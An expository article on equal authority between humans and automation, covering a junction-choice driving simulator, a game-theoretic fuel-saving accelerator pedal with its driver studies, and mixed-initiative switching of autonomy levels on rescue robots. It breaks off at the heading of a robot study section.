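# Equal authority between humans and robots: fuel-saving driver assistance, teleoperated robots and the settling of conflicts

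## What equal authority means

Equal authority is an arrangement in which a person and an automation operate one machine together and have the same right to act on it. It is rare, because one side usually outranks the other. Drivers can override most driver assistance, though a few systems, such as electronic stability control, can override the driver. The two usual examples of equal authority are fuel-saving driver assistance and mobile robots that an operator drives from a distance. Much of the theory comes from one group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, above all from Rothfuß's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (2022).

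### One disagreement, four designs

Rothfuß tested his ideas in a driving simulator. The simulated car steers itself, so the driver and the automation only have to settle which way to go at the next junction. After a three-second countdown, the driver picks a direction on a touchscreen and the automation displays its choice. Both can then add or change proposals until the car enters the junction nine seconds later. The driver can see the traffic at the junction. The automation has data on delays further along every route, but its data on the junction itself may be wrong.

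In a hypothetical case using the simulator's delays of 14.5 seconds for a bus and 29 for a truck, a bus stands on the road straight ahead. The driver sees it and wants to turn left, where the road looks clear. The automation has no record of the bus but has a record of a truck on the route that starts with the left turn, so it ranks going straight first. Going straight is 14.5 seconds quicker.

With a human leader, the car turns left. The automation may display another choice, but it accepts the driver's without resistance, and the trip takes longer than necessary. With a machine leader, the car goes straight whatever the driver taps, which happens to be the right choice here. If the two vehicles were swapped, with the truck standing ahead and the bus waiting on the left-hand route, the same rule would lose 14.5 seconds, because the automation would still have no record of what is standing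 in front of the car.

Traded authority means that the lead passes between the human and the machine. Rothfuß's example is a car that monitors how distracted the driver is, takes over the choice of manoeuvre when attention lapses and hands it back afterwards. The driver would turn left when attentive but end up going straight when distracted.

Under equal authority, both partners keep to their choice until one gives way. Suppose each holds out longer the more it stands to lose. The driver thinks 14.5 seconds are at stake and the automation's estimate is 29, so the driver gives way first and the car goes straight. With the vehicles swapped, the automation gives way first and the car turns left. The pair gets both cases right, although neither partner receives the other's information. This is roughly what Rothfuß means when he writes that such a process can fuse information implicitly. It works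 only if the stakes determine who holds out longer. It fails if the driver never gives in, out of habit or pride, and if both partners are unyielding, they reach the junction without an agreement.

### Authority, ability, responsibility

Authority here means a partner's right to act and to have its action take effect. Rothfuß describes it in terms of rank, where the actions of a partner with little authority take effect only once the partner above it has broken down or reached its goals. Authority differs from ability, which is whether a partner can do all or part of the task without help. The driver at the junction cannot see the truck, for example, but still has the same right to choose. Authority also differs from responsibility, which concerns who answers for the outcome. Rothfuß leaves responsibility out as a matter of liability beyond the scope of a technical thesis.

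The level of automation is how much of the task the machine is currently doing by itself, from manual control to full autonomy. A high level does not imply a high rank. The simulated car does all of its own driving, but in the equal designs it cannot impose a turn on a driver from the start.

Two further terms describe who acts when. In traded control, human and machine take turns, while in shared control they act on the same task at the same time, for example by both turning one steering wheel. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) makes much the same distinction and uses the term "cooperative control" where each side has its own subtasks.

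Two partners can share control of a machine without having equal authority over it. In *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the driver and the controller both steer all the time, but the driver leads when they disagree. The car adds their steering commands together, with weights that sum to one. It also computes a running index by multiplying the two commands and integrating the product over a time window. The index is positive while both steer the same way and negative when they steer against each other. Once it turns negative, the driver receives the dominant weight.

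The tilt can also go the other way. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) blends the two commands for each of two arms as

$$u = \alpha\, u_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{human}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 0.9,$$

where a neural network sets α from moment to moment. The cap leaves the operator at least 10% of the command, as a minimum of human supervision in a delicate task. But if operator and robot issue equally strong and opposite commands while α stands at 0.9, the arm moves the robot's way with 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the robot's command. The operator's right to act never lapses, and at that moment it achieves very little.

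Traded control requires a way to decide who triggers the trade. Designers often write a fixed switching rule. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), working independently of the Karlsruhe group, instead treat the takeover as a game in *Flip Co-op*. They include who has control in the system's equations and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither partner gains by changing only its own. This gives switching a firmer basis than an improvised rule, but it does not make the partners equal, because an equilibrium can still favor one of them.

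### The definition, and what it leaves open

Rothfuß calls an interaction between human and machine "emancipated" if both have equal authority, by which he means an "equal right to act". He intends the definition for machines whose functions are assured and for cases where working as equals brings some benefit to the pair. The general requirement that people must be able to switch the machine off still applies.

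Only the human has the right to end the interaction, by switching the machine off. A driver prepared to do this at every disagreement would effectively be the leader. Equality in this literature therefore applies within the joint task, and the human decides whether there is a joint task.

The larger gap is that an equal right to act does not determine whose choice the machine carries out if the partners still disagree when time runs out. Final precedence is the right to have one's choice carried out at that point. The car at the junction has to take one road, so a design must settle who has final precedence. Rothfuß built two designs with equal partners, and they settle it in opposite ways. In the one based on negotiation theory, the automation gives in as a last resort, so the driver's choice stands after nine seconds. In the one based on game theory, the automation insists and its choice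 stands.

Each of the two equal designs contains a tie-break, and at the deadline they act just like the human-led and machine-led designs with which Rothfuß compares them. They differ in the nine seconds before it, when the automation may hold out or concede depending on what is at stake. Rothfuß presents the pair as closing the gap between the two kinds of leadership, which seems fair as long as "equal" isn't taken to mean that neither side ever wins by rule. The tie-break may also matter before the deadline, because a partner who knows that the rule favours them has a reason to wait. Rothfuß did not tell his participants which design they were dealing with, but someone who drove the same car to work every day would presumably find out.

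*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses the terms "soft protection" and "hard protection", which help to separate the right to act from the right to final precedence. If a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind, soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still override it by pushing harder. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. The automation has a right to act in both cases, but the driver has final precedence under soft protection, while the automation has it under hard protection.

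Some activities never reach a point where someone must have the last word. *MOSAAIC* (2025) classifies six systems in which people create something together with an AI, and in four of them the human holds all the authority. The two with shared authority are LuminAI, which improvises dance with a person, and Shimon, which improvises with musicians. Neither has a fixed goal or produces a finished work that would require a final decision. This suggests a link between equal authority and activities that need no final decision, though six systems are a small sample.

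### Equal on one level, unequal on another

A task has parts, and authority can differ between them. Rothfuß describes this with a layer model he calls the butterfly model, after its shape. The human forms one wing and the automation the other, with the machine and its surroundings in between. Both wings have the same levels. The top one, the decomposition level, splits the task into the manoeuvres that could lead from A to B.

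Below it, on the decision level, a partner chooses among these manoeuvres, such as turning left or going straight. A partner has to choose before the current manoeuvre ends and may have to revise the choice if the traffic changes. On the trajectory level, a partner plans a path for the turn that is quick enough and keeps a safe distance from obstacles. On the action level, it moves the steering wheel and the pedals. The result at each level becomes a requirement for the level below, and each level reports success or failure to the one above. The human and the automation may pursue different goals on any level, as long as they can resolve the resulting conflicts.

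In the simulator, the human and the car have equal authority only at the decision level, since the car plans and drives the turn by itself. With a fuel-saving assistant, the driver and the system share authority at lower levels, over the path and the controls. On some teleoperated robots, the operator and the robot have an equal right to change the level of automation. A description of equal authority is therefore incomplete unless it says which level it applies to.

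The level also limits which compromises are possible. A car can average two steering commands that differ by a few degrees and usually get a sensible angle. But when the choice is between turning left and going straight on, averaging would steer the car into the building on the corner. On the decision level one side therefore has to give way, which is why much of the theory deals with when and how people concede.

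Rothfuß offers the levels as a taxonomy for sorting designs and does not claim that they exist in the human mind. He points out that the earlier layer models lack evidence for their layers. Other researchers divide the levels differently, some by time horizon (strategy, tactics, operation).

### A test with arrows

*Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* (2025), also from Karlsruhe, turns the butterfly model into a test from graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them. The graph has a point for every level of each partner, one for the machine, and one for each interface, such as a tablet. Arrows show where energy or information flows from one point to another.

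The human and the automation are equal on a level only if the arrows form a closed loop, leading from the human's point on that level to the automation's point on the same level and back. The route can be direct, through a tablet on which both display their choice, or it can run through lower levels, as when a robot estimates where a person wants to go from the force of their hand. A leader-follower design, by contrast, has a root, which is a point with arrows going out and none coming in.

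The loop is necessary because, without an arrow leading back to the human's decision, the automation cannot affect that decision and can only adapt.

Of the six published systems tested, four have a loop on the action level, only the junction car has one on the decision level, and none has one on the trajectory level. In one of the six, a vehicle with a manipulator arm, the operator moves the arm while the automation drives the vehicle, and the two influence each other through their control inputs. But the automation derives its target path from what the operator does, so the operator leads on the trajectory level. Another is a robot whose planned path bends when a person pushes against it. The person leads while pushing, and the robot leads the rest of the time.

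However, a closed loop does not prove that the two sides have equal influence, because its arrows show only that signals get through, not how much weight they have. In a simulation from the same paper, a modelled person and a robot arm position a heavy object together, each with a different target. The object comes to rest between the two targets but nearer to the robot's, even though the loop on the action level is closed. This happens because the model penalizes the robot's force less than the human's. The two go on pushing against each other indefinitely.

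The test also fails to detect final precedence. In Rothfuß's human-led design, the automation can display a proposal, the driver can take it into account, and the driver's choice goes back to the automation through the same interface. This is a closed loop on the decision level, yet the driver's choice always prevails. The test can rule equality out, which is useful when a system is described as more of a partnership than its connections allow, but it cannot establish equality.

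### For and against a leader

The strongest argument for equality, illustrated by the bus and the truck, is that each side has information the other lacks, and a leader can disregard the follower's. Rothfuß accepts that in simple cases the car could just show the driver its data. If a navigation system displays the travel time of every route, and the driver has nothing to add and also wants to arrive quickly, both reach the same choice and authority no longer matters. But he argues that real situations are too complex for this, and that people can take in only so much at once. The argument for equality therefore depends on limits to how much information the partners can exchange, and it should weaken as interfaces improve. Rothfuß adds that equality is beneficial if both partners are about equally good at deciding on their own.

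He also appeals to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only supervise an automated system lose track of the situation and react badly when its performance drops. This is a serious objection to full autonomy and to a machine leader, but a weaker one to a human leader, because a driver who decides at every junction is still in the loop.

Inagaki and Sheridan challenge human leadership on different grounds. They argue that whether the human should have final authority over the automation depends on the context. In their example, a driver has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then heeds the warning. Automatic braking needs only the first two. With invented probabilities of 95%, 99% and 80%, the warning works in about 75% of cases and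 the automatic brake in about 94%. False alarms are equally frequent under both, but they do more harm when the car acts on them, because needless emergency braking can cause a collision from behind. The argument supports letting the machine take over briefly, which is traded authority. With only a second or two to act, a negotiation between equals would be worse than either a warning or automatic braking.

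Rothfuß lists three reasons why most designers choose a leader, nearly always the human. A human-led design is simpler because the designer does not need a model of how people argue and concede. It also keeps liability clear, since the human remains responsible for the whole system's decisions, and the law usually gives the human the higher authority anyway. Finally, designers expect people to accept it more readily than an automation that resists them.

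The point about simplicity is hard to dispute, because equality requires models of negotiation that take a lot of work to build. Whether people will accept resistance from a machine is an empirical question, and Rothfuß bets the other way, that they might if the machine concedes in a recognisably human manner. A leader also guarantees a decision. Two equal partners can both refuse to give way, so the designer has to specify beforehand what the machine does in that case, which at the junction meant picking a side after all.

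## Fuel-saving driver assistance: two controllers on one car

A disagreement about speed allows a compromise, unlike one about which way to turn at a junction. If the driver wants to travel at 100 km/h and a fuel-saving assistant calculates 80, the car can travel at 88. This makes fuel saving a good case for equal authority. Both driver and assistant act on the speed, but the driver wants to save time or be comfortable, while the assistant is designed to reduce fuel consumption. Their disagreement is seldom dangerous. It adds a few seconds to the trip or uses a little more fuel, and it can last the whole trip without being settled in favour of either side.

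As at the junction, the driver and the assistant also have different information. The assistant can look up the speed limits and bends over the next few kilometres and calculate how best to approach them, while the driver can see a tractor ahead and knows how urgent the trip is. The stakes are usually low, but overtaking is an exception, because a pedal that resists then could keep the car on the wrong side of the road for longer.

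Driver behaviour can cause fuel consumption to vary by up to 35%, according to *An intelligent driver assistance system for improving commercial vehicle fuel economy*.

### Two forces on one pedal

Flad's (2017) Karlsruhe doctoral thesis on game theory in driver assistance, *Kooperative Regelungskonzepte auf Basis der Spieltheorie und deren Anwendung auf Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, describes an assistant that works through the accelerator pedal. The driver presses the pedal while an actuator applies its own torque. The sum of the two torques moves the pedal, and the pedal's angle determines how hard the engine works. Because the driver and the assistant act on the same pedal, they can also communicate through these forces. For example, a driver who feels resistance before a bend learns that the assistant is working towards a lower speed.

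The actuator can only push the pedal against the driver's foot, so the assistant can slow the car but not accelerate it. If the actuator pulled the pedal down, the pedal would drop away from a foot resting on it, the car would speed up, and the driver could not hold the pedal back.

The driver and the assistant are far from equal in ability, because the driver could do the whole trip alone and the assistant could not. Flad also built a steering assistant, and he calls the two sides structurally equal in that case, since each can turn the wheel both ways and either could steer without the other. On the pedal, they are equal only in their right to act. The assistant's torque takes effect whether or not the driver agrees, and the driver's torque always takes effect too. No rule settles conflicts between them. A driver who insists on going faster has to press harder against the assistant's torque,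 which works as long as the driver's leg is stronger than the actuator.

The fuel-saving version needs only a map and the car's position, which keeps it cheap. Without cameras or radar, however, it can't detect the traffic around the car and may push toward a speed that makes no sense there, so it is important that the driver has the right to resist.

### Why both can end up worse off

An invented example shows what can happen when two such partners each do the best they can for themselves. Let x be the change in speed, in km/h, that results from the driver's push u₁ and the assistant's push u₂. The driver would like to go 10 km/h faster, and the assistant's target is no change. Each side pays for missing its target and for the effort of pushing:

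$$x = u_1 + u_2, \qquad J_1 = (x-10)^2 + u_1^2, \qquad J_2 = x^2 + u_2^2.$$

With the assistant off, the driver pushes 5 and the car gains 5 km/h, which is the driver's compromise between speed and effort. The driver's cost function then equals 25 + 25 = 50. With the assistant on, its best reply to a push of 5 is −2.5. The driver's best reply to that is 6.25, the assistant's next reply is about −3.1, and so on. The pushes settle at 6.67 and −3.33, the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own push. The car gains 3.33 km/h, and half of the driver's effort goes into cancelling the assistant's.

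The players in a Nash equilibrium choose on equal terms, as Flad points out, because no player has to commit before another. The usual alternative is the leader-follower solution of the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits first, knowing how the other side will reply, but does not overrule it. A driver who leads knows that the assistant will cancel half of every push, so pushing hard isn't worth the effort, and the driver stops at 4.

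| Arrangement | Driver's push | Assistant's push | Speed change | Driver's cost | Assistant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant off | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Nash equilibrium | 6.67 | −3.33 | 3.33 | 88.9 | 22.2 |
| Driver leads | 4 | −2 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Assistant leads | 6 | −2 | 4 | 72 | 20 |
| Joint optimum | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

The joint optimum is the pair of pushes with the lowest total cost. Both partners are better off there than in the Nash equilibrium, and in this example both are also better off if either of them leads. Equal rights without coordination can therefore leave both sides worse off. A leader can never do worse than in the Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its Nash push. The follower also gains here because the leader pushes less, but this is not guaranteed in other games.

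Equal authority without coordination also affects the driver and the assistant unevenly. Compared with having no assistant, the driver's cost rises by 38.9, while the assistant's falls by 2.8.

Even when the joint optimum is known, the driver and the assistant may not reach it, because each can lower its own cost by moving away from it. If the driver pushes 2, the assistant can cut its cost from 20 to 2 by pushing −1 instead of 2. The driver has a similar incentive to push 4. Flad illustrates the same problem with a textbook market in which two firms would both earn more by producing 2 units each, but end up producing 2.5.

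A pedal that can only push back cannot reach the joint optimum, which requires it to push forwards. With such a pedal, the best joint result comes when the driver pushes 3.33 and the assistant doesn't push. The car gains as much speed as in the Nash equilibrium, but the costs drop to 55.6 and 11.1 because the driver and the assistant no longer push against each other.

### From one push to a whole drive

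A real driver and assistant push all the time, and each push affects the speed for seconds afterwards. The mathematics for this is the differential game, in which several players act on one system that changes over time. The system has a state z(t), a list of numbers such as speed and pedal angle. Each player i has an input uᵢ(t) and a cost function. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the game takes the form

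$$\dot z = A z + B_1 u_1 + B_2 u_2,$$

$$J_i = z(T)^{\top} F_i\, z(T) + \int_0^T \left( z^{\top} Q_i z + u_i^{\top} R_i u_i \right) dt.$$

The matrix A describes how the car behaves without input from either player, and B₁ and B₂ describe how the two inputs affect it. Qᵢ sets how heavily player i penalizes deviations of the state from the target, Rᵢ how heavily it penalizes its own effort, and Fᵢ how much the state at the final time T matters to it. The formulas express the state as its deviation from a target that both players share. If their targets differ, as in the speed example, the formulas have extra terms, but the method is the same.

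If each player plans its input for the whole period, the Nash equilibrium has the form

$$u_i(t) = -R_i^{-1} B_i^{\top} P_i(t)\, z(t),$$

where the matrices P₁ and P₂ solve the coupled Riccati equations

$$\dot P_i = -A^{\top} P_i - P_i A - Q_i + P_i \left( B_1 R_1^{-1} B_1^{\top} P_1 + B_2 R_2^{-1} B_2^{\top} P_2 \right), \qquad P_i(T) = F_i.$$

Pᵢ(t) measures how much a small change in the state at time t affects player i's later costs. A computer starts from the end, where P equals F, and works backwards to the present. With a single controller, the bracket would contain one term and the equation would be the standard one from optimal control. With two players, both P₁ and P₂ appear in each equation, so neither player's plan can be calculated without the other's. The back-and-forth between 5, −2.5 and 6.25 is a simpler case of the same dependence.

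Other groups have applied such games to cars. The review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) cites game-theoretic work on steering, lane changes and car following. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) treats driver and assistant as two players who each apply a torque and incur quadratic penalties for straying from a reference path. Solving Riccati equations gives both torques, but the purpose is a smooth takeover, not lower fuel consumption.

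Flad makes the strong assumptions that every player knows the system, its starting state and the other players' cost functions and limits, and that everyone acts rationally. Even then, a differential game may have no Nash equilibrium, one, or infinitely many. An equilibrium also does not guarantee that the car behaves stably.

His model of the car has six state variables: the driver's torque, the assistant's torque, the pedal's angle and its rate of change, and the engine's torque and speed. The driver's muscles and the assistant's actuator both take time to build up force, so each has its own delay. The model is simple, but in a 30-second acceleration from 10 to 120 km/h, the car speed it predicted stayed within 0.4 km/h of a detailed commercial simulation.

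Air resistance and gear changes make the car's behavior nonlinear. The program therefore approximates the car by a linear model around its current speed, calculates the equilibrium, predicts the resulting speeds and gear changes, and repeats the calculation using those predictions. About ten rounds are enough. In the driving tests, the assistant ran this whole procedure every 50 milliseconds, each time covering the next ten seconds.

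### Estimating the driver's cost function

To calculate an equilibrium, the assistant needs the driver's cost function, which nobody can look up. Flad first decides on its form. He models the driver as a controller who looks some seconds ahead and chooses the cheapest course. Leaving out minor terms, the cost is

$$J_F = \int_{t_0}^{t_0 + 10\,\mathrm{s}} \left[ q\,(\omega - \omega_F)^2 + R\,u_F^2 + \Delta R\,\dot u_F^2 \right] dt,$$

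where ω is the speed of the engine, which stands for the speed of the car in a given gear, and ω_F is the driver's target for it. The other two terms count effort on the pedal and abrupt changes in that effort. The target follows from whichever of three speeds is lowest: the one the driver would like, the one that keeps a minimum time gap to the car in front, and the one that keeps a minimum time to collision.

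To find the weights q, R and ΔR that fit a particular person, a program starts from a recorded drive and looks for the weights under which that drive would have been the best. This reverses ordinary optimisation, which starts from the weights and calculates the best drive. In principle the program can guess a set of weights, calculate what a driver with those weights would do, compare the result with the recording and adjust the guess until the two match. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the best drive unchanged.

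The speed example shows a difficulty with this. A driver who pushes 5 with the assistant off may have a target of 10 and mind the effort as much as the missing speed, or may have a target of 5 and not mind effort at all. A known push of −2 from the assistant would distinguish these cases, because the driver would push 6 in the first and 7 in the second.

Flad avoided this problem in the tests by fixing the target. Participants first drove a separate course (eight kilometres long in the fuel study) without assistance and were told to keep to the signposted speed. He estimated their weights from part of that drive. People driving to work have no such instruction, so the method would be less reliable for them. It also assumes that a driver's cost function stays the same once the pedal starts to resist, which may well be false for someone who dislikes being corrected.

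The estimates from his earlier study of distance keeping look plausible. Drivers mainly wanted to hold their speed with little effort, and they differed in how they weighed steady speed against low effort. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024), which also builds shared control on linear-quadratic games, draws on several later methods for inferring the objective functions of people who share a task with a machine.

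### Choosing the assistant's cost function

The designer can choose the assistant's cost function but not the driver's, and Flad uses this choice to add the coordination that the plain Nash equilibrium lacks. He starts from an overall objective and searches for the assistant cost function that, with this particular driver, leads to the equilibrium scoring best on that objective. The assistant's cost function need not be the same as the overall objective, and usually shouldn't be.

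In the speed example, suppose the overall objective is to minimize x² + u₂². An assistant that pursues exactly this objective reaches a value of 22.2. If the designer has it count its own effort double and minimize x² + 2u₂², the equilibrium moves to a speed change of 4, with pushes of 6 from the driver and −2 from the assistant. The value of the original objective is then 16 + 4 = 20. The assistant does better because it pushes less, and the value of the driver's objective also falls, from 88.9 to 72.

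These numbers match the row of the table where the assistant leads, because the designer accounts for the driver's reaction when choosing the assistant's cost function and so makes the first move on the assistant's behalf. The driver and the assistant still meet the definition of equal authority while driving, though a driver might reasonably want to know that the assistant was designed using a model of the driver.

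The content of the overall objective matters more than this head start. For the fuel study, Flad used two terms:

$$J_G = \int \left[ q_G\,(\omega - \omega_G)^2 + R_G\, u_A^2 \right] dt.$$

The first penalises departures from the most economical speed, expressed as engine speed, and the second penalises the assistant's torque u_A. Neither travel time nor the driver's effort is included. Although the assistant has equal standing with the driver on the pedal, it only has to reckon with the driver's wishes and does not aim to satisfy them. Flad's method would allow any other objective, so a designer could add the driver's effort and come closer to the joint optimum.

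Finding the right cost function took a computer three to four hours per participant. It only has to happen once, before the drive.

### Twenty-five kilometres of country road

Flad recruited ten people, mostly Karlsruhe students, for the fuel study, which used a driving simulator that does not move. They drove a simulated diesel Golf along a copy of a real road south of the city, nearly 25 kilometres long, with oncoming traffic but no hills. Each person drove the route three times, in varying order: without assistance, with a gentle setting (R_G = 2) and with a strong one (R_G = 0.5). They did not know how the assistant worked or which setting was active. They were told to obey the traffic rules.

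| Average of ten drivers | No assistant | Gentle setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel (litres) | 2.80 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Trip time (minutes) | 26.55 | 27.59 | 28.00 |
| Driver's torque (Nm) | 4.76 | 6.09 | 8.33 |
| Assistant's torque (Nm) | – | 2.45 | 6.78 |

Flad reports fuel savings of 6.6% with the gentle setting and 10.3% with the strong one. These savings are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 and 0.004), although his test assumes normally distributed data, which may not hold for a sample of ten drivers. He calculates that a perfectly economical drive would have used 2.33 litres, so the settings achieved 39% and 60% of the possible saving. That optimum is approximate, because one participant used only 2.27 litres. The calculated optimum also corresponds to 9.3 litres per 100 km, which seems high for a diesel Golf on a flat road, so the percentages are probably more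 reliable than the litre figures.

The assistant saved fuel but made trips longer. With the strong setting, drivers saved 0.29 litres and arrived almost a minute and a half later. The strong setting added only 25 seconds compared with the gentle one, so its main drawback was the pushing rather than the delay.

Both partners pushed harder as the assistant became more insistent, as expected from the speed example. In that example, the driver's push is 5 without assistance, 6 when the assistant's effort weight is 2, and 7.5 when it is 0.5. The assistant's push in the same three cases is 0, 2 and 5. These numbers resemble the measured torques only by coincidence, because the units are unrelated. In the recordings, both torques rose together in bends and where the speed limit changed, if the driver was not driving economically there.

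Two participants dealt with the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. One went along with it, met hardly any resistance and drove almost at the calculated optimum in both settings. Another, already economical without help, fought the strong setting with more than 10 Nm on each side and used 2.74 litres, up from 2.48. With the gentle setting, three of the ten participants used slightly more fuel than before. Overall, the assistant helped wasteful drivers most and did little for economical ones.

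The strong setting saved more fuel, but participants liked it less. On the German scale of school grades, they rated the gentle setting 0.6 grades better than driving without assistance and the strong setting 0.6 grades worse, though neither difference was statistically significant. They found the strong setting's interventions disturbing but still considered it more helpful than no assistance. Flad concludes that a manufacturer has to balance savings against acceptance, which it can do by adjusting a single number, R_G. A two-day simulator study cannot show where that balance would lie after a few months, when drivers might have got used to the resistance or learned to ignore it.

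### Other pedals, and other ways to hold a driver back

Pedals that push back are older than this work. Nissan put the first one into a production car, the Infiniti FX, in 2009 to help the driver keep a distance from the car in front. By early 2016, according to Flad, very few other models had one. The earlier designs he reviews follow fixed rules that engineers worked out by experiment. For example, a simple pedal for car following becomes stiffer when the gap gets too small. The driver can overcome the resistance by pressing harder, and the design includes no model of how the driver will react.

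Flad compared his assistant with such a pedal, designed by Mulder and colleagues, in a separate test with ten drivers. They followed a car that was driven to make keeping a distance difficult. Without help, the typical time gap was 0.49 seconds. The rule-based pedal raised it to 0.61 seconds and Flad's game-based one to 0.69. The game-based pedal pushed four times as hard, at 18.3 Nm against 4.6, but drivers gave it the better grade, 2.9 against 3.8 on a scale where 1 is best.

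This seems at odds with the fuel study, where drivers preferred the weaker push. A possible reason is that a driver close behind another car has their own reason to slow down, whereas a driver on an empty road does not. If so, drivers accept resistance when it serves an aim they share. Saving fuel would then be a harder test for equal authority than safety, because the driver's and the system's aims differ.

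On a more realistic drive in the same study, the assistant cut speeding by 28% on average, although with ten drivers this could be due to chance. The two drivers who sped most also improved most, one of them going from 22 km/h over the limit to 8 km/h over. The harder the assistant pushed, the more participants felt patronised, but Flad interprets their answers overall as a sign that authority was balanced between driver and automation.

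He also reports on an assistant that takes the opposite approach. It makes small changes to the pedal signal, using a model of human perception to keep them below what a driver notices. In first trials it saved about 2.5% of the fuel, a quarter of what the strong pedal achieved. Participants neither noticed nor adapted, and nobody felt patronised. But drivers cannot push back against changes they can't perceive, so this assistant avoids disagreement by concealing it, which is hard to reconcile with equal authority.

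Designs that give one side more authority come in two kinds. One kind leaves the final decision to the driver. *Driver Modeling and Implementation* weighs the driver's preferences against fuel consumption in a single calculation and displays the resulting advice, which the driver is free to ignore. The driver and the system don't compete for control, because the calculation settles the compromise before the driver sees the advice. Such feedback can help keep drivers from returning to old habits after a course in economical driving, but their acceptance depends on how much the system disturbs them, which is a reason to adapt it to each driver's style.

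The assistant in *An intelligent driver assistance system for improving commercial vehicle fuel economy* either advises the driver or limits engine torque, depending on the situation. A torque limit is hard protection in Inagaki and Sheridan's sense, because pressing the accelerator harder has no effect while the limit applies. A haulage firm that pays for the fuel may well prefer such a limit, within what the law allows a vehicle to withhold from its driver.

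*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) models a car that combines the driver's and the automation's commands by weight. If the driver's weight is zero, nothing the driver does can reduce the tracking error, so the model predicts that the driver will minimise effort by doing nothing. This prediction, which comes from a modelled driver rather than observed ones, describes the opposite extreme from the pedal study, where drivers whose input still affected the car pushed harder the more the assistant resisted.

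## Teleoperated robots: who may change the level of automation

The driver and the assistant push the accelerator pedal at the same time, and the car responds to the sum of the two. A robot searching a damaged building usually has one driver at a time, either a person watching its camera from a safe distance or its own navigation software. If the two have equal authority, their decisions about who should drive can conflict.

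Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) argue in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* that robots should give their operators more help. They cite two disaster responses. Rescue workers sent robots under the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001. After the tsunami of 2011, workers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant drove robots through the damaged buildings for hours at a time, wearing protective suits and with only brief training. The Fukushima robots had some autonomous functions, but the operators did not trust them and drove entirely by hand.

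Chiou and colleagues used a Pioneer-3DX, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and gave it two levels of automation. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad while watching the camera image and a map on a laptop. In autonomy, the operator clicks a point on the map, and the robot plans a route and drives there.

### Who can switch

Under human-initiative control, only the operator can switch between the two levels, by pressing a button on the joypad. Under mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the robot's software can switch at any moment. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the term this way for a robot with the same two modes. The operator chooses the destination under both kinds of control, so mixed initiative gives the operator and the software an equal right to change the level of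 automation but not to decide where the robot goes.

Many machines have several levels of automation without giving the human and the automation equal authority. Rothfuß describes a car in which the driver changes the level by gripping the steering wheel more tightly or pressing a button, while the car changes it only in emergencies. He also describes a robot that a person steers through a brain-computer interface. The automation makes the final decision on direction because the interface is slow and the person's input may arrive too late.

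The main reason to let software change the level of automation is that the operator may be unable to. An operator who is busy sketching a victim's position for the rescue team may leave the robot idle in a corridor, and one who has lost the radio link can't send it commands. Software can also return control to the operator when the robot's navigation gets stuck.

### How the expert-guided switcher works

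The software needs a way to detect when the robot is making poor progress. Chiou and colleagues compare the robot's progress with that of an "expert", a second navigation program running in the background. The expert uses the robot's position, the destination and a map of the building to calculate the shortest path and how fast the robot should be moving along it. The calculation leaves out obstacles that are missing from the map, so the result is an upper limit on what the robot could achieve.

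The error at time t is the expert's speed minus the robot's speed towards the goal:

$$e_t = s_E - s_R.$$

A robot often slows down for a moment without being in trouble, so the program smooths the error with a moving average in which recent values count most:

$$E_t = 0.06\, e_t + 0.94\, E_{t-1}.$$

The robot can drive at 0.4 m/s, but its acceleration limits keep each new speed command within 0.1 m/s of its current speed, so the error can't exceed 0.1 m/s. If the robot has been keeping up with the expert and then stops suddenly, the raw error jumps to 0.1 m/s, while the smoothed error rises to 0.006, then 0.012, and passes 0.07 after 20 readings.

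Chiou and colleagues derived the value 0.07 from an earlier experiment in which operators switched levels whenever they saw fit. They replayed those drives through the program with many combinations of smoothing and threshold. They then chose the combination whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for every switch that no operator had made. The robot's criterion for a serious delay is therefore an average of what the operators had found serious.

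Their first version simply switched whenever the smoothed error exceeded this threshold. In a pilot test it switched far too often. The second version uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong to several categories to different degrees. An error of 0.07 m/s, for instance, is "large" to a degree of 0.25 and "medium" to a degree of about 0.67. Three rules then decide:

1. If the error is small or medium, leave the level as it is.
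2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the level as it is.

The system follows the rule that applies to the highest degree. With the published category limits, "large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.074 m/s. A robot that stops dead reaches that value after 22 readings, so in this case the fuzzy version waits only slightly longer than the crude one, which takes 20. The exception for reversing may account for much of the improvement, because a robot that is backing out of a corner makes no progress towards its goal even though whoever is driving is probably doing the right thing.

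Each change of level switches control of the robot from the operator to the navigation, or back. The laptop sounds an alarm like the one for engine failure in an aircraft, a synthetic voice announces the new level, and a message appears on the screen. For the next couple of seconds, the program restarts its average and cannot switch again, but the operator can.

The design assumes that each partner is willing to take or give up control when the program switches, and that whoever receives control can correct what was going wrong.

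### Sixteen operators in a simulated maze

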